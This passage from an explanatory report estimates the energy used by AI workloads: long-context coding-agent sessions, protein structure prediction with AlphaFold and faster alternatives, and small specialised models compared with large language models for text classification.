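Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues estimate how much energy this takes, using published data on GitHub Copilot, a coding agent. Its median request had a context of 68,000 tokens, of which 63,000 came from the cache, and an answer of 247 tokens. On Llama 3.1 8B, the formula gives 1,788 joules without caching and 669 with it. Re-reading accounts for 86% of the 669 joules. The total is 4.8 times the 138 joules for the request described above, which has the same 5,000 new tokens and no cached ones. A more ordinary chat request, with 1,000 tokens in and 100 out, would take about 24 joules by the same formula.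 One median Copilot request takes nearly 30 times as much energy as that, and an agent makes many such requests.

### Measured tokens, assumed energy

Claude Code records the exact token count of every model call on the user's own machine. Several heavy users have analysed these records, including the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather in *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, August 2026). Over eight weeks he typed 1,138 prompts, which led to more than 14,000 model calls that processed 3.2 billion tokens. Cached context made up 96% of those tokens, and the text the model wrote only 0.4%. He estimates that this used 170 kWh of electricity, with a range of 70 to 330 kWh, or about 150 Wh per prompt. At the rates published for chat prompts, the same number of prompts would have used about 0.3 kWh.

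Couch had done a similar calculation in January. His median session contained five messages, 24 model calls and 592,000 tokens, and he estimated that it used 41 Wh. On a median working day, with two or three agents running at a time, he used about 1,300 Wh, as much as one run of a dishwasher.

The newest and most detailed log, from November 2026, covers ten weeks of Claude Code use by one engineer at a German company (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026, *Re-Reading Is Not Free*). It records 994 prompts, 3,723 model calls and 0.99 billion tokens, 94.8% of them read from the cache. EcoLogits, an existing estimator that considers only the tokens a model writes, gives about 10 kWh for this use. The paper's own model, which adds the energy of reading the cache, gives about 250 kWh, with a range of 105 to 585 kWh.

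The table gives per-prompt figures for each log. The first two rows come from records, the third from assumptions or models, and the last is the product of the second and third.

| | Couch | Hausfather | Vartziotis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls per prompt | 5 | 12 | 4 |
| Tokens per prompt | 120,000 | 2.9 million | 1 million |
| Energy per million tokens | 69 Wh | 53 Wh | 10 or 250 Wh |
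| Energy per prompt | 8 Wh | 150 Wh | 10 or 250 Wh |

Hausfather's prompts used almost 20 times as much energy as Couch's because they involved over 20 times as many tokens. Their estimates of energy per token agree closely, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the estimates share a method and an assumption. Couch started from Epoch AI's estimate that a prompt of 100,000 tokens with an answer of about 530 tokens uses 40 Wh. He divided this between input and output by assuming that energy is proportional to Anthropic's prices, which are five times as high for output tokens as for input tokens. This gave 390 Wh per million input tokens, 1,950 per million output tokens and 39 per million cached tokens, a result he calls "napkin math". Hausfather applied three published methods to his own token counts, including Couch's. His central assumption for cached tokens was the same one-tenth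 price ratio that Couch used, and his range comes largely from varying that ratio between 1% and 25%.

Vartziotis and colleagues instead calculate the energy of moving the cached numbers out of the chip's memory, which avoids relying on prices. Their estimate is weakest in its calibration, because they fitted their energy model to requests with 500 tokens in and 500 out, then applied it to contexts about a hundred times longer. About 90% of the estimated energy comes from this extrapolation, which no one has checked against measured energy use. They say their figures lie towards the high end of what is plausible. With the smallest assumed model size and the energy that an H100 needs to read its memory at full speed, their total falls to 33 kWh.

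EcoLogits is almost certainly too low for agents because it counts no energy for reading the context. In experiments on three open models, Vartziotis and colleagues found that the time to write each token grew almost in proportion to the length of the context, whether or not the context came from the cache, and more time on the chip means more energy. A reasonable range is therefore 30 to 250 Wh per million tokens, which includes the rates that Couch and Hausfather used. Hausfather's 3.2 billion tokens would then use roughly 100 to 800 kWh, so his upper limit of 330 kWh may be too low.

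Energy use also depends heavily on working habits. In the logs, the cached context per call grew from 70,000 to 372,000 tokens as the engineer's sessions went on, because each new task carried over the text of earlier ones. Vartziotis and colleagues calculate that starting a fresh session for every task would have cut the energy by up to 61%. The real reduction would be smaller, since the agent would sometimes have to look up information again.

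### A coding task on a meter

Of the studies covered here, only Luo and colleagues measured an agent's energy use directly. They ran Qwen3.8-27B on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real faults in published software, and recorded the power of the whole server. One task took about 2,989 kilojoules (830 Wh) at an average power of 1,406 watts, so it ran for about 35 minutes.

That number doesn't represent commercial agents, because the server handled one task at a time. While the agent ran tests or searched files, GPU power fell from about 800 watts to 150 and the CPUs stayed busy, so the machine used electricity without producing any text. A commercial service would process other users' requests during those gaps. Judging by the energy per token, the model wrote about 51,000 tokens per task. At the energy per token the same server achieved with a full load of chat requests,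 those tokens would take only 13 Wh. But agents have much longer contexts than chats, so 13 Wh is too low. On a server shared efficiently among many users, this task would take somewhere between 13 and 830 Wh, and a larger model would need more.

*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper by Bistline and colleagues for the carbon-accounting company Watershed, compares the energy used by agents with that of other uses of AI. Hausfather reads its chart as spanning more than five orders of magnitude, from thousandths of a watt-hour for classifying a piece of text to 50–500 Wh for an agent that makes 5 to 50 calls to a leading model. The paper's summary gives a more cautious spread of over two orders of magnitude. Bistline and colleagues derived the figures for agents by scaling up the energy of a chat prompt, not by measurement. Hausfather notes that his median session, about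 600 Wh, is at the top of their range, but his main estimate uses their energy factors, so it doesn't independently confirm their figures.

### Are these users typical?

All three logs come from people who write software or analyse data for a living, and hardly anyone else uses AI as they do. Hausfather accepts that people like him are far from typical users. Ostrovsky reports that over 90% of American AI users use free chatbots, which need little computing for each answer. The 0.3 Wh figure is right for these users.

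The Copilot data address part of the objection because they come from the service's ordinary traffic and show that long, mostly cached contexts are normal for people who use coding agents. Hausfather is unusual mainly in how many model calls each of his prompts sets off. At Couch's rates, the median Copilot request would use about 5 Wh, so a prompt that set off five requests would use 25 Wh, about 80 times the energy of a chat prompt.

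Heavy users can account for a large share of electricity use even if they are rare. One of Hausfather's prompts uses about as much energy as 600 median Gemini prompts. If one prompt in 600 were like his and the rest were like the median Gemini prompt, that one would use about as much electricity as the other 599 combined.

A second objection is that most companies publish no energy figure per token, so every estimate for a commercial agent depends on guesses. Anthropic, whose agent produced all three logs, has published neither a per-token nor a per-prompt figure. Bistline and colleagues expect disclosure to bring estimates down, since outside benchmarks don't capture the efficiency of large services. Disclosure has lowered estimates for chat. Estimates for agents could be wrong in either direction, because ignoring batching makes them too high and ignoring cached context makes them too low.

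Couch's post includes a rough check of his per-token energy rates against a separate estimate of Anthropic's power use. He spent about $17.50 on a day that used an estimated 1,300 Wh, or about 75 Wh per dollar. At Anthropic's revenue of around $10 billion a year at the time, that implies about 85 megawatts for all of the company's inference. Josh You of Epoch AI had separately estimated at least 80 megawatts. If Couch's rates were ten times too high, the implied power would fall to about 8 megawatts, far below You's estimate. If they were ten times too low, inference would need 850 megawatts, most of the capacity Anthropic was thought to have. The check would not reveal an error of two or three times in either direction.

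Even with better data, researchers would still have to choose a unit of measurement. Mytton, in *Energy use of AI inference*, argues for counting energy per completed task instead of per prompt. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a review from November, also suggests this measure and describes the energy use of agents as largely unexplored. A large model that fixes a fault at the first attempt could use less energy per completed task than a small one that fails three times. Calculating this requires a record of which tasks succeeded, and none of the three logs includes one.

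## Energy used to predict one protein structure

Predicting the structure of one protein usually takes more electricity than answering a chat prompt. A short chat answer uses about 0.3 Wh. For a typical test protein, the fastest recent software uses about 3 to 4 Wh, and the original AlphaFold 2 software used several hundred Wh. These figures exclude the energy used for training.

Most figures for the energy used to predict one protein structure are estimates based on running times, which researchers usually publish. Only one of the studies covered here metered the electricity, and only for part of the job.

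### The database search and the neural network

The related sequences that the database search collects in the MSA are mostly versions of the same protein in other species. They help predict the structure because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution. If one mutates, a matching change in the other can preserve the contact, so positions that change together are probably close to each other.

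The original software runs the search on ordinary processors (CPUs). *ParaFold* (2021), which describes a version of AlphaFold for supercomputers, reports that the databases take up more than 2 terabytes and that the search for one protein can take hours, partly because the program reads from so many scattered places in the files.

A sensitive search program compares the new protein with every known sequence in a database. For each comparison, it fills in a table, with a row for each amino acid in one protein and a column for each in the other, and scores how well the two match. The work is proportional to the length of the protein multiplied by the size of the database. In *GPU-accelerated homology search with MMseqs2*, Kallenborn, Chacon and colleagues (2025) tested their search program on 30 million sequences, or about 11 billion amino acids. Searching this database for a protein of 250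 amino acids requires 2.75 trillion table cells. One Nvidia L40S GPU filled about 11 trillion cells a second.

After the search, a neural network on a GPU turns the MSA into a structure. AlphaFold 2 and 3 keep a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids and refine it in dozens of blocks. AlphaFold 3 then starts from random atom positions and uses the table to remove the randomness step by step.

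### Why long proteins take so much more energy

If amino acid A is near B in a protein, and B is near C, then A cannot be far from C. AlphaFold applies this rule by updating each pair of amino acids using every possible third amino acid. A protein of 256 amino acids has 16.8 million such triples, and one of 1,024 has 1.07 billion, which is 64 times as many for four times the length.

*SimpleFold* (2025), the paper on a structure predictor of that name, reports how long several networks take to run on one H100 GPU, excluding the search. The energy figures in the table are based on a power draw of 0.6 to 1 kilowatt for the GPU and its share of the server.

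| Amino acids | AlphaFold 2 | Energy | ESMFold | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3.7 s | 0.6–1.0 Wh | 1.1 s | 0.2–0.3 Wh |
| 256 | 8.0 s | 1.3–2.2 Wh | 1.7 s | 0.3–0.5 Wh |
| 512 | 25.5 s | 4–7 Wh | 7.4 s | 1.2–2.1 Wh |
| 1,024 | 111.5 s | 19–31 Wh | 43.6 s | 7–12 Wh |

Doubling a protein's length from 512 to 1,024 residues makes AlphaFold 2 take 4.4 times as long. This is less than the eightfold increase expected from cubic scaling because the computation in other parts of the network grows more slowly. For short proteins, fixed overheads hide most of the growth.

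ESMFold needs no search, so predicting the structure of a short protein with it uses about as much energy as a chat prompt. It is the main exception to the rule that folding uses more energy. *Balancing speed and precision in protein folding*, a comparison from January 2026, included ESMFold and the similar OmegaFold because they need much less time and computing power than AlphaFold 2. They are often less accurate, especially for proteins unlike those they were trained on.

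SimpleFold also needs no MSA, and it doesn't use the table of pairs. Its largest version, with 3 billion parameters, took 15.6 seconds for a protein of 256 amino acids, about twice as long as AlphaFold 2's network. For 1,024 amino acids, it took 44.6 seconds, less than half as long as AlphaFold 2's network.

### Why one protein often needs many predictions

Predicting one structure usually takes more than one run of the network. The standard procedure for AlphaFold 2 runs all five versions of the trained model and keeps the prediction with the highest confidence score. Each version also feeds its output back through the network several times, which is known as recycling. The default is three recycles, or four passes per version. *Integrating AlphaFold2 models and clinical data*, a study of short segments that proteins use to bind each other, used 24 recycles for some predictions and 72 for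 others, or 25 and 73 passes.

AlphaFold 3 draws five candidate structures for each random seed, the number that starts its random choices. Most of the extra energy for generating more candidates comes from adding seeds. Each new seed runs the whole network again, though it doesn't repeat the database search, while the five candidates from one seed share the first part of the network's computation.

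Running extra seeds can be worth the energy. Pazienza (2026), in *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction*, ran AlphaFold 3 on 60 proteins that each bind a small molecule. With one seed, the top-ranked candidate placed the molecule correctly about 70% of the time. With five seeds, at least one of the 25 candidates was correct for 85 to 87% of the proteins, although the user still has to identify a correct one.

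In *Auto-Research Agent on MSA Organization to Improve Protein-Protein Complex Structure Prediction* (2026), generating 25 candidate structures took an average of 8.0 minutes on one Nvidia RTX 5880 GPU, excluding the search. If the machine drew 0.4 to 0.7 kW, the 25 candidates used about 50 to 90 Wh in total.

Some research needs far more energy. Certain proteins switch between two shapes, and one way to find both is to give AlphaFold 2 many different subsets of the MSA. *SF-Cluster* (2026) ran the model about 17,000 times while testing such a method on a handful of small proteins. In SimpleFold's tests, a run took three to four seconds for proteins of similar length. At that speed, the 17,000 runs would use roughly 10 to 17 kWh, as much as tens of thousands of chat prompts.

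### The NVIDIA benchmark

*Highly efficient protein structure prediction on NVIDIA RTX Blackwell and Grace-Hopper* (Didi, Sohani and colleagues, 2025) timed the whole process on 20 difficult proteins of 95 to 949 amino acids. The proteins came from CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest in which teams predict structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published.

The original AlphaFold 2 software took an average of 2,425 seconds (about 40 minutes) per protein, including 1,977 seconds for the search. The fastest new combination took 15.9 seconds, with 10.3 spent on a search that runs on the GPU and 5.6 on a version of the network optimised for Nvidia's chips. Accuracy was similar, with an average TM-score of 0.69 for the original and 0.67 for the fastest version, each with an uncertainty of 0.05. The TM-score measures how closely a prediction matches the real structure on a scale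 from 0 to 1.

Most of the paper's authors work for Nvidia, which sells the chips, so they have a commercial interest in a large speed-up. The 152-fold difference between those two times is also not an exact comparison, because the 2,425 seconds match an earlier test by Kallenborn and colleagues, which ran all five AlphaFold 2 models, whereas the 15.9 seconds cover one. The original software took 2,093 seconds to run a single model on the same new GPU, and Didi and colleagues claim a speed-up of 131 times.

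An independent test suggests that the slow baseline is realistic. *Comprehensive assessment of protein loop modeling programs on large-scale datasets* reports that AlphaFold 2 took an average of 35.8 minutes per protein on one set of proteins and 49.4 on another. The researchers used 20 CPU cores and one V100S, an older GPU, and made five predictions per protein.

The baseline is less representative of what researchers use now. ColabFold, a popular free version of AlphaFold 2 with a faster search program, took 94.6 seconds in the same benchmark when the search ran on CPUs and 44.7 seconds when it ran on the GPU. The new software is 2.8 times as fast as ColabFold with the GPU search.

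The fastest version also has a limit on protein length, because it reserves GPU memory in advance. On an L40S with 48 gigabytes it ran out of memory on a protein of 496 amino acids, and on an H100 with 80 gigabytes it failed on one of 949. Only the chip with 96 gigabytes handled all 20 proteins.

### AlphaFold 3 on a desktop computer

There is good evidence that a few GPUs are enough to run single AlphaFold predictions. Kim, Kwon and Zhao of the University of California, San Diego, ran AlphaFold 3 on a server with an H100 GPU and on a desktop with an RTX 4080, a GPU sold mainly for video games (*AlphaFold3 Workload Characterization*, 2025). The desktop handled all five test samples, which ranged from 306 to 1,395 amino acids and nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA).

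The prediction for the largest sample, nine protein chains and one RNA strand, at first ran out of memory and crashed. It ran after the researchers doubled the desktop's main memory to 128 gigabytes and let the program use some of it for data that did not fit on the GPU.

The desktop often finished sooner than the server despite its weaker GPU, because its CPU ran at a higher speed and the search took 70 to 90% of the running time on complex inputs. An idle GPU still draws some power during the search, so using an H100 can waste energy as well as money. *ParaFold* avoids this by running the search and the network as separate jobs and reserving no GPU for the search.

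Some predictions need more memory than a desktop computer has, however. Kim and colleagues found that searching for relatives of an RNA strand of 621 nucleotides took 79 gibibytes of memory (a gibibyte is slightly larger than a gigabyte), and a strand of 1,135 nucleotides took 644 gibibytes. A strand of 1,335 nucleotides failed even on the server, which had 768 gibibytes available. A protein of 1,000 amino acids needed less than one gibibyte.

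The energy a prediction uses depends on the chip's power draw and running time, not only on the number of chips. In Pazienza's tests, an H100 took 103 seconds to make an AlphaFold 3 prediction for an input of up to 1,024 tokens, and an L4, a small low-power GPU, took 656 seconds with the same settings. The L4 is rated at 72 watts, so it would use at most 13 Wh. The H100 is rated at 350 or 700 watts, depending on the version, which gives 10 or 20 Wh. The two chips use similar amounts of energy, although the H100 is more than six times as fast. A faster setting for part of the network cut the L4's time to 349 seconds and its energy to about 7 Wh.

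### From seconds to watt-hours

Kallenborn and colleagues made the one direct measurement of energy, and it covers only the search. They read the power sensors built into the CPUs, GPUs and memory, then multiplied average power by running time. On four L40S GPUs, their search used about 81 times less energy than JackHMMER, one of the programs in the original AlphaFold 2 search. On a smaller machine with one L4 GPU, it used 95 times less. A single L40S was 177 times as fast as JackHMMER, so the search saved less energy than time.

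Estimating the energy used by the whole process requires multiplying the running time by an assumed power draw. The test machine for the original software had two CPUs rated at a combined 450 watts and a GPU rated at 350 watts. It plausibly averaged 0.5 to 1 kilowatt, depending on how busy the parts were and how much power the memory and fans used. The newest GPU in the Nvidia benchmark is rated at 600 watts by itself, so 0.6 to 1 kilowatt is a reasonable range for the fast versions.

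The desktop row in the table is based on Kim and colleagues' smallest protein-only sample, which has 484 amino acids. The network stage took about 100 seconds, including 29 seconds for starting up, preparing the program for the GPU and shutting down. If the search took 75 to 80% of the total time, as it did for simpler samples, the whole job took 400 to 500 seconds.

| Software | Time per protein | Assumed power | Energy |
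|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, original, five models | 2,425 s | 0.5–1 kW | 340–670 Wh |
| AlphaFold 2, independent test, five models | 36–49 min | 0.3–0.5 kW | 180–410 Wh |
| AlphaFold 3 on a desktop, 484 amino acids | 400–500 s | 0.3–0.5 kW | 30–70 Wh |
| ColabFold, search on CPUs | 94.6 s | 0.5–1 kW | 13–26 Wh |
| ColabFold, search on GPU | 44.7 s | 0.6–1 kW | 7–12 Wh |
| Fastest version in the Nvidia benchmark | 15.9 s | 0.6–1 kW | 3–4 Wh |

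The metered search offers a rough check on the last row. At 0.5 to 1 kilowatt, the original search used 275 to 550 Wh. Dividing that by 81 to 95 gives 3 to 7 Wh for the GPU search, and the network adds 1 to 2 Wh. The total, about 4 to 8 Wh, is somewhat higher than the estimate from running time, perhaps because Kallenborn and colleagues used older GPUs and a different database. By either estimate, the fastest software uses less than 10 Wh per protein.

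The energy per structure also depends on how many proteins a user processes in one session. On Kim and colleagues' server, starting up and preparing the program took over 75% of the network stage for small inputs. In Pazienza's tests, preparation took 33 of the 43 seconds that an H100 needed for an input of up to 256 tokens. Someone who predicts thousands of structures in one session can spread the energy used for this preparation across all of them.

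### Comparison with a language model

Predicting one structure with the fastest software uses about as much energy as 10 to 15 ordinary chat prompts. With the original AlphaFold 2 software, it uses about as much as 1,100 to 2,200 prompts. Both ranges would be slightly higher if the protein figures included data-centre cooling, as the chat figures do.

A leading LLM is too large for one GPU, while AlphaFold runs on a gaming computer. Predicting a protein structure can still use more energy than generating an LLM answer because it occupies the hardware for longer. In the Microsoft researchers' example, where eight GPUs serve many users together, a 300-token answer takes up about 0.13 seconds of the server's time, equivalent to about one second of a single GPU. The fastest protein software occupies its GPU for about 16 seconds per structure, usually for one user at a time.

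A session with a coding agent uses more energy than predicting one structure with most protein software. Couch's median session used an estimated 41 Wh, about as much as predicting ten structures with the fastest software or one with AlphaFold 3 on a desktop. Hausfather's median session used about 600 Wh, as much as predicting one structure with the original AlphaFold 2 software.

*Auto-Research Agent on MSA Organization* describes an LLM agent that tried to improve AlphaFold 3's predictions of how proteins bind to each other. The agent repeatedly reorganised the multiple sequence alignments (MSAs) and reran AlphaFold 3. For 238 targets, the agent used 840 million tokens and AlphaFold 3 used 156 GPU-hours. Each target needed an average of 115 LLM calls and 6.6 rounds of prediction.

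If each GPU drew 0.4 to 0.7 kilowatts, AlphaFold 3 used about 260 to 460 Wh per target. If the LLM used 30 to 250 Wh per million tokens, as estimated for coding agents, its total was about 110 to 880 Wh. These ranges overlap, so the LLM may have used as much electricity as the protein model it was running. If scientists increasingly run specialised models through agents, estimates of the energy used per prediction will have to include both.

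### The claim of 3 kg of CO2 per structure

ReAdvance's *Lowering Impacts of AI*, a newsletter issue for scientists, reports a much higher figure for AlphaFold, 3 kg of CO2 equivalent to predict one protein of 2,500 amino acids. At the average carbon intensity of US electricity in 2020, that implies about 7 kWh, the same energy as 23,000 chat prompts.

The newsletter credits the figure to Lannelongue and appears to take it from his 2023 review with Inouye, the source of the 3.92 tonnes for training AlphaFold 2. It gives no hardware or running time. The number may come from a running time in the AlphaFold 2 paper by Jumper and colleagues, where one model took 18 hours to process a protein of 2,500 amino acids on a V100, a 300-watt GPU. The chip would use 5.4 kWh in that time. If the rest of the machine and the building added 30%, the total would be 7 kWh, which matches the 3 kg almost exactly.

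If that is the origin, the figure is out of date. The 18 hours apply to the CASP14 contest settings, in which the network processed each protein several times and averaged the results. Jumper and colleagues found that this barely improved accuracy and stopped doing it for most predictions, which cut the time to 2.1 hours. With that time, the same calculation gives about 0.35 kg for one model, or 1.8 kg for all five.

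The length of the protein matters even more. Few proteins have 2,500 amino acids, and the longest in the Nvidia benchmark had 949. Jumper and colleagues report that predicting a protein of 384 amino acids takes 1.1 minutes without the repetition, which works out to about 7 Wh and 3 grams of CO2. Excluding the search, the 3 kg figure is therefore about a thousand times too high for a protein of ordinary length.

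### Looking up a structure instead of computing it

Many scientists use AlphaFold without running it, by downloading predicted structures from the AlphaFold database, which Google DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) maintain together. EMBL-EBI's *Reducing the carbon footprint of scientific computing* presents the database as an example of building something once and reusing it many times, since laboratories no longer have to recompute the same structures. Laboratory guides now recommend checking the database first. *Protocol for deriving distance restraints from AlphaFold*, a 2025 guide for researchers who determine structures in the laboratory, advises computing a structure only if it is missing from the database or the researcher wants a new prediction.

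Downloading a protein structure takes very little energy. Even if a server drawing 500 watts spent a full second on the download alone, it would use 0.14 Wh, about half as much as a chat prompt.

The energy attributed to each download of a structure includes a share of the energy used to predict it. If the prediction took 10 Wh and 100 laboratories download the structure, each download's share is 0.1 Wh. If nobody downloads it, the 10 Wh is wasted. A database saves energy overall only if the predictions it prevents would have used more energy than computing all its entries, including those nobody uses. If a bulk run and a laboratory's own run use the same energy per structure, the database must prevent more than one prediction per entry on average. Bulk runs are usually more efficient, which lowers that threshold. If they use a tenth of the energy, the threshold is one prevented prediction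 for every ten entries.

A database of natural proteins also lacks some of the structures that researchers want to predict. Drug developers who need to know how a protein binds to thousands of candidate molecules have to compute each combination, and protein designers have to compute a structure for each sequence they test that doesn't exist in nature.

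## The same task done by a small specialised model and a large general one

Testing whether specialisation saves energy requires a task that both small specialised models and large general ones can do, because a chat answer and a protein structure are different products. Researchers have mostly used text classification, which means sorting texts into categories. The specialised models usually need between a few hundredths and a tenth of the energy a general model needs per use, and sometimes far less, but they are often less accurate. The figures in this section are for inference unless stated otherwise.

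### The founding experiment

Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell (2023), in *Power Hungry Processing*, measured the energy use of 88 models on ten tasks. For each task they took the eight most downloaded specialised models on Hugging Face and ran each model on 1,000 inputs from each of three datasets, one input at a time, on an A100 GPU. On average, classifying a text took 0.002 Wh, summarising one took 0.049 Wh and generating an image took 2.9 Wh.

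They also gave three of the tasks to eight multipurpose models from the Flan-T5 and BLOOMz families, with 0.2 to 11 billion parameters. These models received a plain instruction and no examples. The table gives emissions per 1,000 uses. All the experiments ran in the same data-centre region, so the ratios between models also apply to energy.

| Task | Specialised models | Multipurpose models | Ratio |
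|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | 0.32 g | 2.66–4.67 g | 8–15 |
| Answering science questions from a passage | 0.3 g | 10 g | 33 |
| Summarising a text | 4–10 g | 20–30 g | 2–7 |

In these examples the gap is about one order of magnitude for classification and question answering, though Luccioni and colleagues describe it as "orders of magnitude". It is smaller for summaries, which both kinds of model have to write out word by word. Model size explains only part of the gap. A specialised question-answering model emitted 0.70 g per 1,000 uses, while the two smallest multipurpose models, with a few hundred million parameters each, emitted about 2.35 g.

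The multipurpose models were more accurate on average in text classification. All the models processed one input at a time, without batching, and the energy figures include the idle power of seven other GPUs in the same machine. Both choices raise the energy per use above what a busy service would need.

### A test on letters from the public

Zschache and Hartwig (2025), in *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*, repeated the comparison with newer models on a real administrative task. They work for the German Environment Agency, which has to forward public objections to the right department. They used 378 published comments on the search for a nuclear waste site, in 14 categories. The specialised models learned from half of the comments, and all the models then sorted the other half. The LLMs received only the list of categories.

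In the best specialised model, a network with 278 million parameters turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a simple linear formula then picks the category. The table gives the energy of each run divided by its 189 texts.

| Model | Energy per text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model on embeddings | 0.0006 Wh | 57% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.03 Wh | 45% |
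| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.26 Wh | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.26 Wh | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B (reasoning) | 3.7 Wh | 46% |

Zschache and Hartwig found that, on comments about nuclear waste, a specialised model was the most accurate and used about 400 times less energy than the best LLM. On each of four public datasets, however, at least one LLM was more accurate than every specialised model. On news articles, Llama 3.1 70B was right 88% of the time and the linear model 83%. On Yelp reviews, the best LLM reached 68% and the linear model 43%, a gap that could justify the extra electricity. Zschache and Hartwig suggest that the LLMs may have seen some of the public datasets in training, which is unlikely for the nuclear waste comments.

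The exact ratios are unreliable because the software sampled power only every 15 seconds, while the linear model finished in under two seconds. The linear model appeared to use 0.12 Wh on the 189 comments but 0.0021 Wh on 200 news items, and differences in text length are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The 70B and 72B LLMs took nearly a second per text to write a category name, and the 7B and 8B ones took about 0.2 seconds, which suggests that the server was not batching requests. With batching, the LLMs would use several times less energy per text, but still much more than the linear model.

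### Reasoning at equal accuracy

In the German test, the reasoning version of Llama 70B used 14 times as much energy as the ordinary version and was slightly less accurate. Yang and Armour (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, metering the GPUs running 86 open models on seven benchmarks with the hardware fully loaded. In 44 cases, they compared the same model with and without reasoning. Reasoning multiplied the energy by 3.7 on average and raised the median score by 4.5 points, but eight models scored lower with reasoning on.

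Models with nearly equal scores can use very different amounts of energy. IBM's Granite 4.2 30B with reasoning scored 77.6 and used 27 times as much energy as Google's Gemma 4 26B without reasoning, which scored 79.5. On every class of hardware, a model without reasoning came within five points of the top score while using a quarter of the energy or less.

Reasoning is more useful on hard problems. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026), raising the reasoning limit from 64 to 1,024 tokens increased a small Qwen model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 26% to 69%. Some of the losses that Yang and Armour recorded also came from their limit on answer length, which cut off between 25% and 62% of the answers from the four Qwen models with the largest losses. Among model set-ups that solved at least 80% of competition mathematics problems,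 the energy per correct answer ranged from 1.5 to 50 Wh, and the lowest figure came from a reasoning model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at medium effort.

When models are matched by size instead of accuracy, the extra energy used by reasoning models varies widely. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public authorities, reports that reasoning models used 14.3 times as much energy as ordinary ones at about 4 billion parameters, but only 1.7 times as much at about 670 billion. Reasoning models also take more energy to train. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), one stage of training the reasoning version of Olmo 3 32B processed 33 times as many tokens as the same stage for the ordinary version.

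### Why the small model uses less

An LLM does the same calculation for each token whether the question is easy or hard. Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards Sustainable NLP* by fixing the lengths of the input and the output. The energy used to sort tweets into 12 categories was within 1% of that used to sort them into three, and summarising an article used about as much energy as copying its first three sentences. Energy use depends on the number of parameters and the number of tokens.

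A specialised classifier is small, reads only the text, and produces its answer in one pass. An LLM also has to read instructions, and it runs everything through a much larger network. In the German test, Qwen 2.5 72B had about 260 times as many parameters as the embedding network, and the instructions made its input two to three times as long. It should therefore have done 500 to 800 times as much computation, roughly in line with the measured 400-fold gap.

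When a language model gives a one-word answer, most of the work is reading the input. Poddar and colleagues found that writing two tokens took only about 12% more energy than writing one. Reasoning models use much more energy to name the same category because they write at length before answering.

### When a specialised model pays back its training

A general model is ready to use, while a specialised one needs labelled examples and a training run. The number of uses at which the specialised model has saved as much energy as it took to make is:

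**payback = energy to build the specialised model ÷ (energy per use of the LLM − energy per use of the specialised model)**

Zschache and Hartwig did not measure training energy, but it must have been tiny for their best model. Training meant embedding 189 texts, which takes about as much energy as the 0.12 Wh test run, and then fitting a linear formula. Sorting a single text with this model instead of Qwen 2.5 72B would save at least as much energy as the training used.

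Labelling could easily take more energy than training. If a person labels one text a minute on a 50-watt laptop, 189 labels take about 158 Wh. The other rows of the table assume that adapting an existing small network takes one hour on a server drawing 1 kilowatt, and that training a small network from scratch takes 10,500 kWh, the figure Luccioni and colleagues report for the smallest BLOOMz model.

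| What it takes to build the specialised model | Energy | Payback against a 7B LLM | Payback against a 72B LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a linear model on embeddings | 0.12 Wh | about 4 uses | 1 use |
| The same, with 189 labels made by hand | 158 Wh | 5,500 uses | 610 uses |
| Adapting an existing small network | 1 kWh | 37,000 uses | 3,900 uses |
| Training a small network from nothing | 10,500 kWh | 390 million uses | 41 million uses |

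If batching cut the LLM's energy per use to a tenth, the payback numbers would be roughly ten times higher. The first three rows leave out the energy used to train both the LLM and the ready-made embedding network or small network.

Specialisation therefore saves energy on tasks repeated thousands of times, such as filtering email, but it may save none on a few hundred texts. The German agency had only 189 comments left to sort, and with labelling included, its specialised model would have used more energy in total than even the 72B model. But the agency would have needed some labels anyway, to check whether the LLM was sorting correctly.

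### A small model at home against a large one in a data centre

A small model does not always use less energy per token, because the hardware it runs on may serve only one person. Stefan Adolf's newsletter article of October 2026 gives a worked example. Adolf (2026), in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, starts from Apple's tests of its Mac Studio desktop computer. With the M5 Ultra chip, the machine drew about 300 watts at peak and wrote 19.69 tokens per second with Qwen 3.8 27B:

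300 watts ÷ 19.69 tokens per second = 15.2 joules per token

An answer of 500 tokens then takes 7,600 joules, or 2.1 Wh, about six times Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh for a ChatGPT query. This arithmetic is right, but in a side comparison Adolf's article overstates a German household's electricity use as about 9 Wh a minute. Annual use of 3,000 to 3,500 kWh is about 6 Wh a minute.

The 2.1 Wh figure is an upper limit because it assumes peak power throughout. Adolf also notes that compressing the model's parameters to four bits each would cut the energy by a factor of three or four. His comparison with ChatGPT is limited because the two models are different and nobody outside OpenAI knows the average length of ChatGPT's answers.

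Luo and colleagues metered a server running the same Qwen model, which allows a fairer comparison. The Mac uses about half as much energy per token as that server does with a single user (29.8 joules), but about 17 times as much as the server does under a heavy load (0.9 joules). The Mac also uses four times the 3.7 joules per token implied by the Microsoft researchers' estimate for models with over 200 billion parameters.

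Metered tests confirm that the difference comes mainly from sharing hardware between requests. Yang and Armour ran seven model set-ups on a server with eight H100 GPUs, first fully loaded and then with one request at a time. With one request, output fell to an eleventh while power fell by only a third, so each token took 6.6 times as much energy. When kept fully busy, Nvidia's small GB10 desktop chip used almost the same energy as a workstation GPU for the same work, counting the whole chip package, so desktop chips are not inherently wasteful.

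In *The Price of Prompting*, Husom, Goknil and colleagues (2024) measured the energy use of a laptop and a workstation, each serving one user. In their data, the laptop used 18 to 25% more energy per token than the workstation for the Gemma and Code Llama models, but less for Phi and Qwen2. They did not test a busy data centre.

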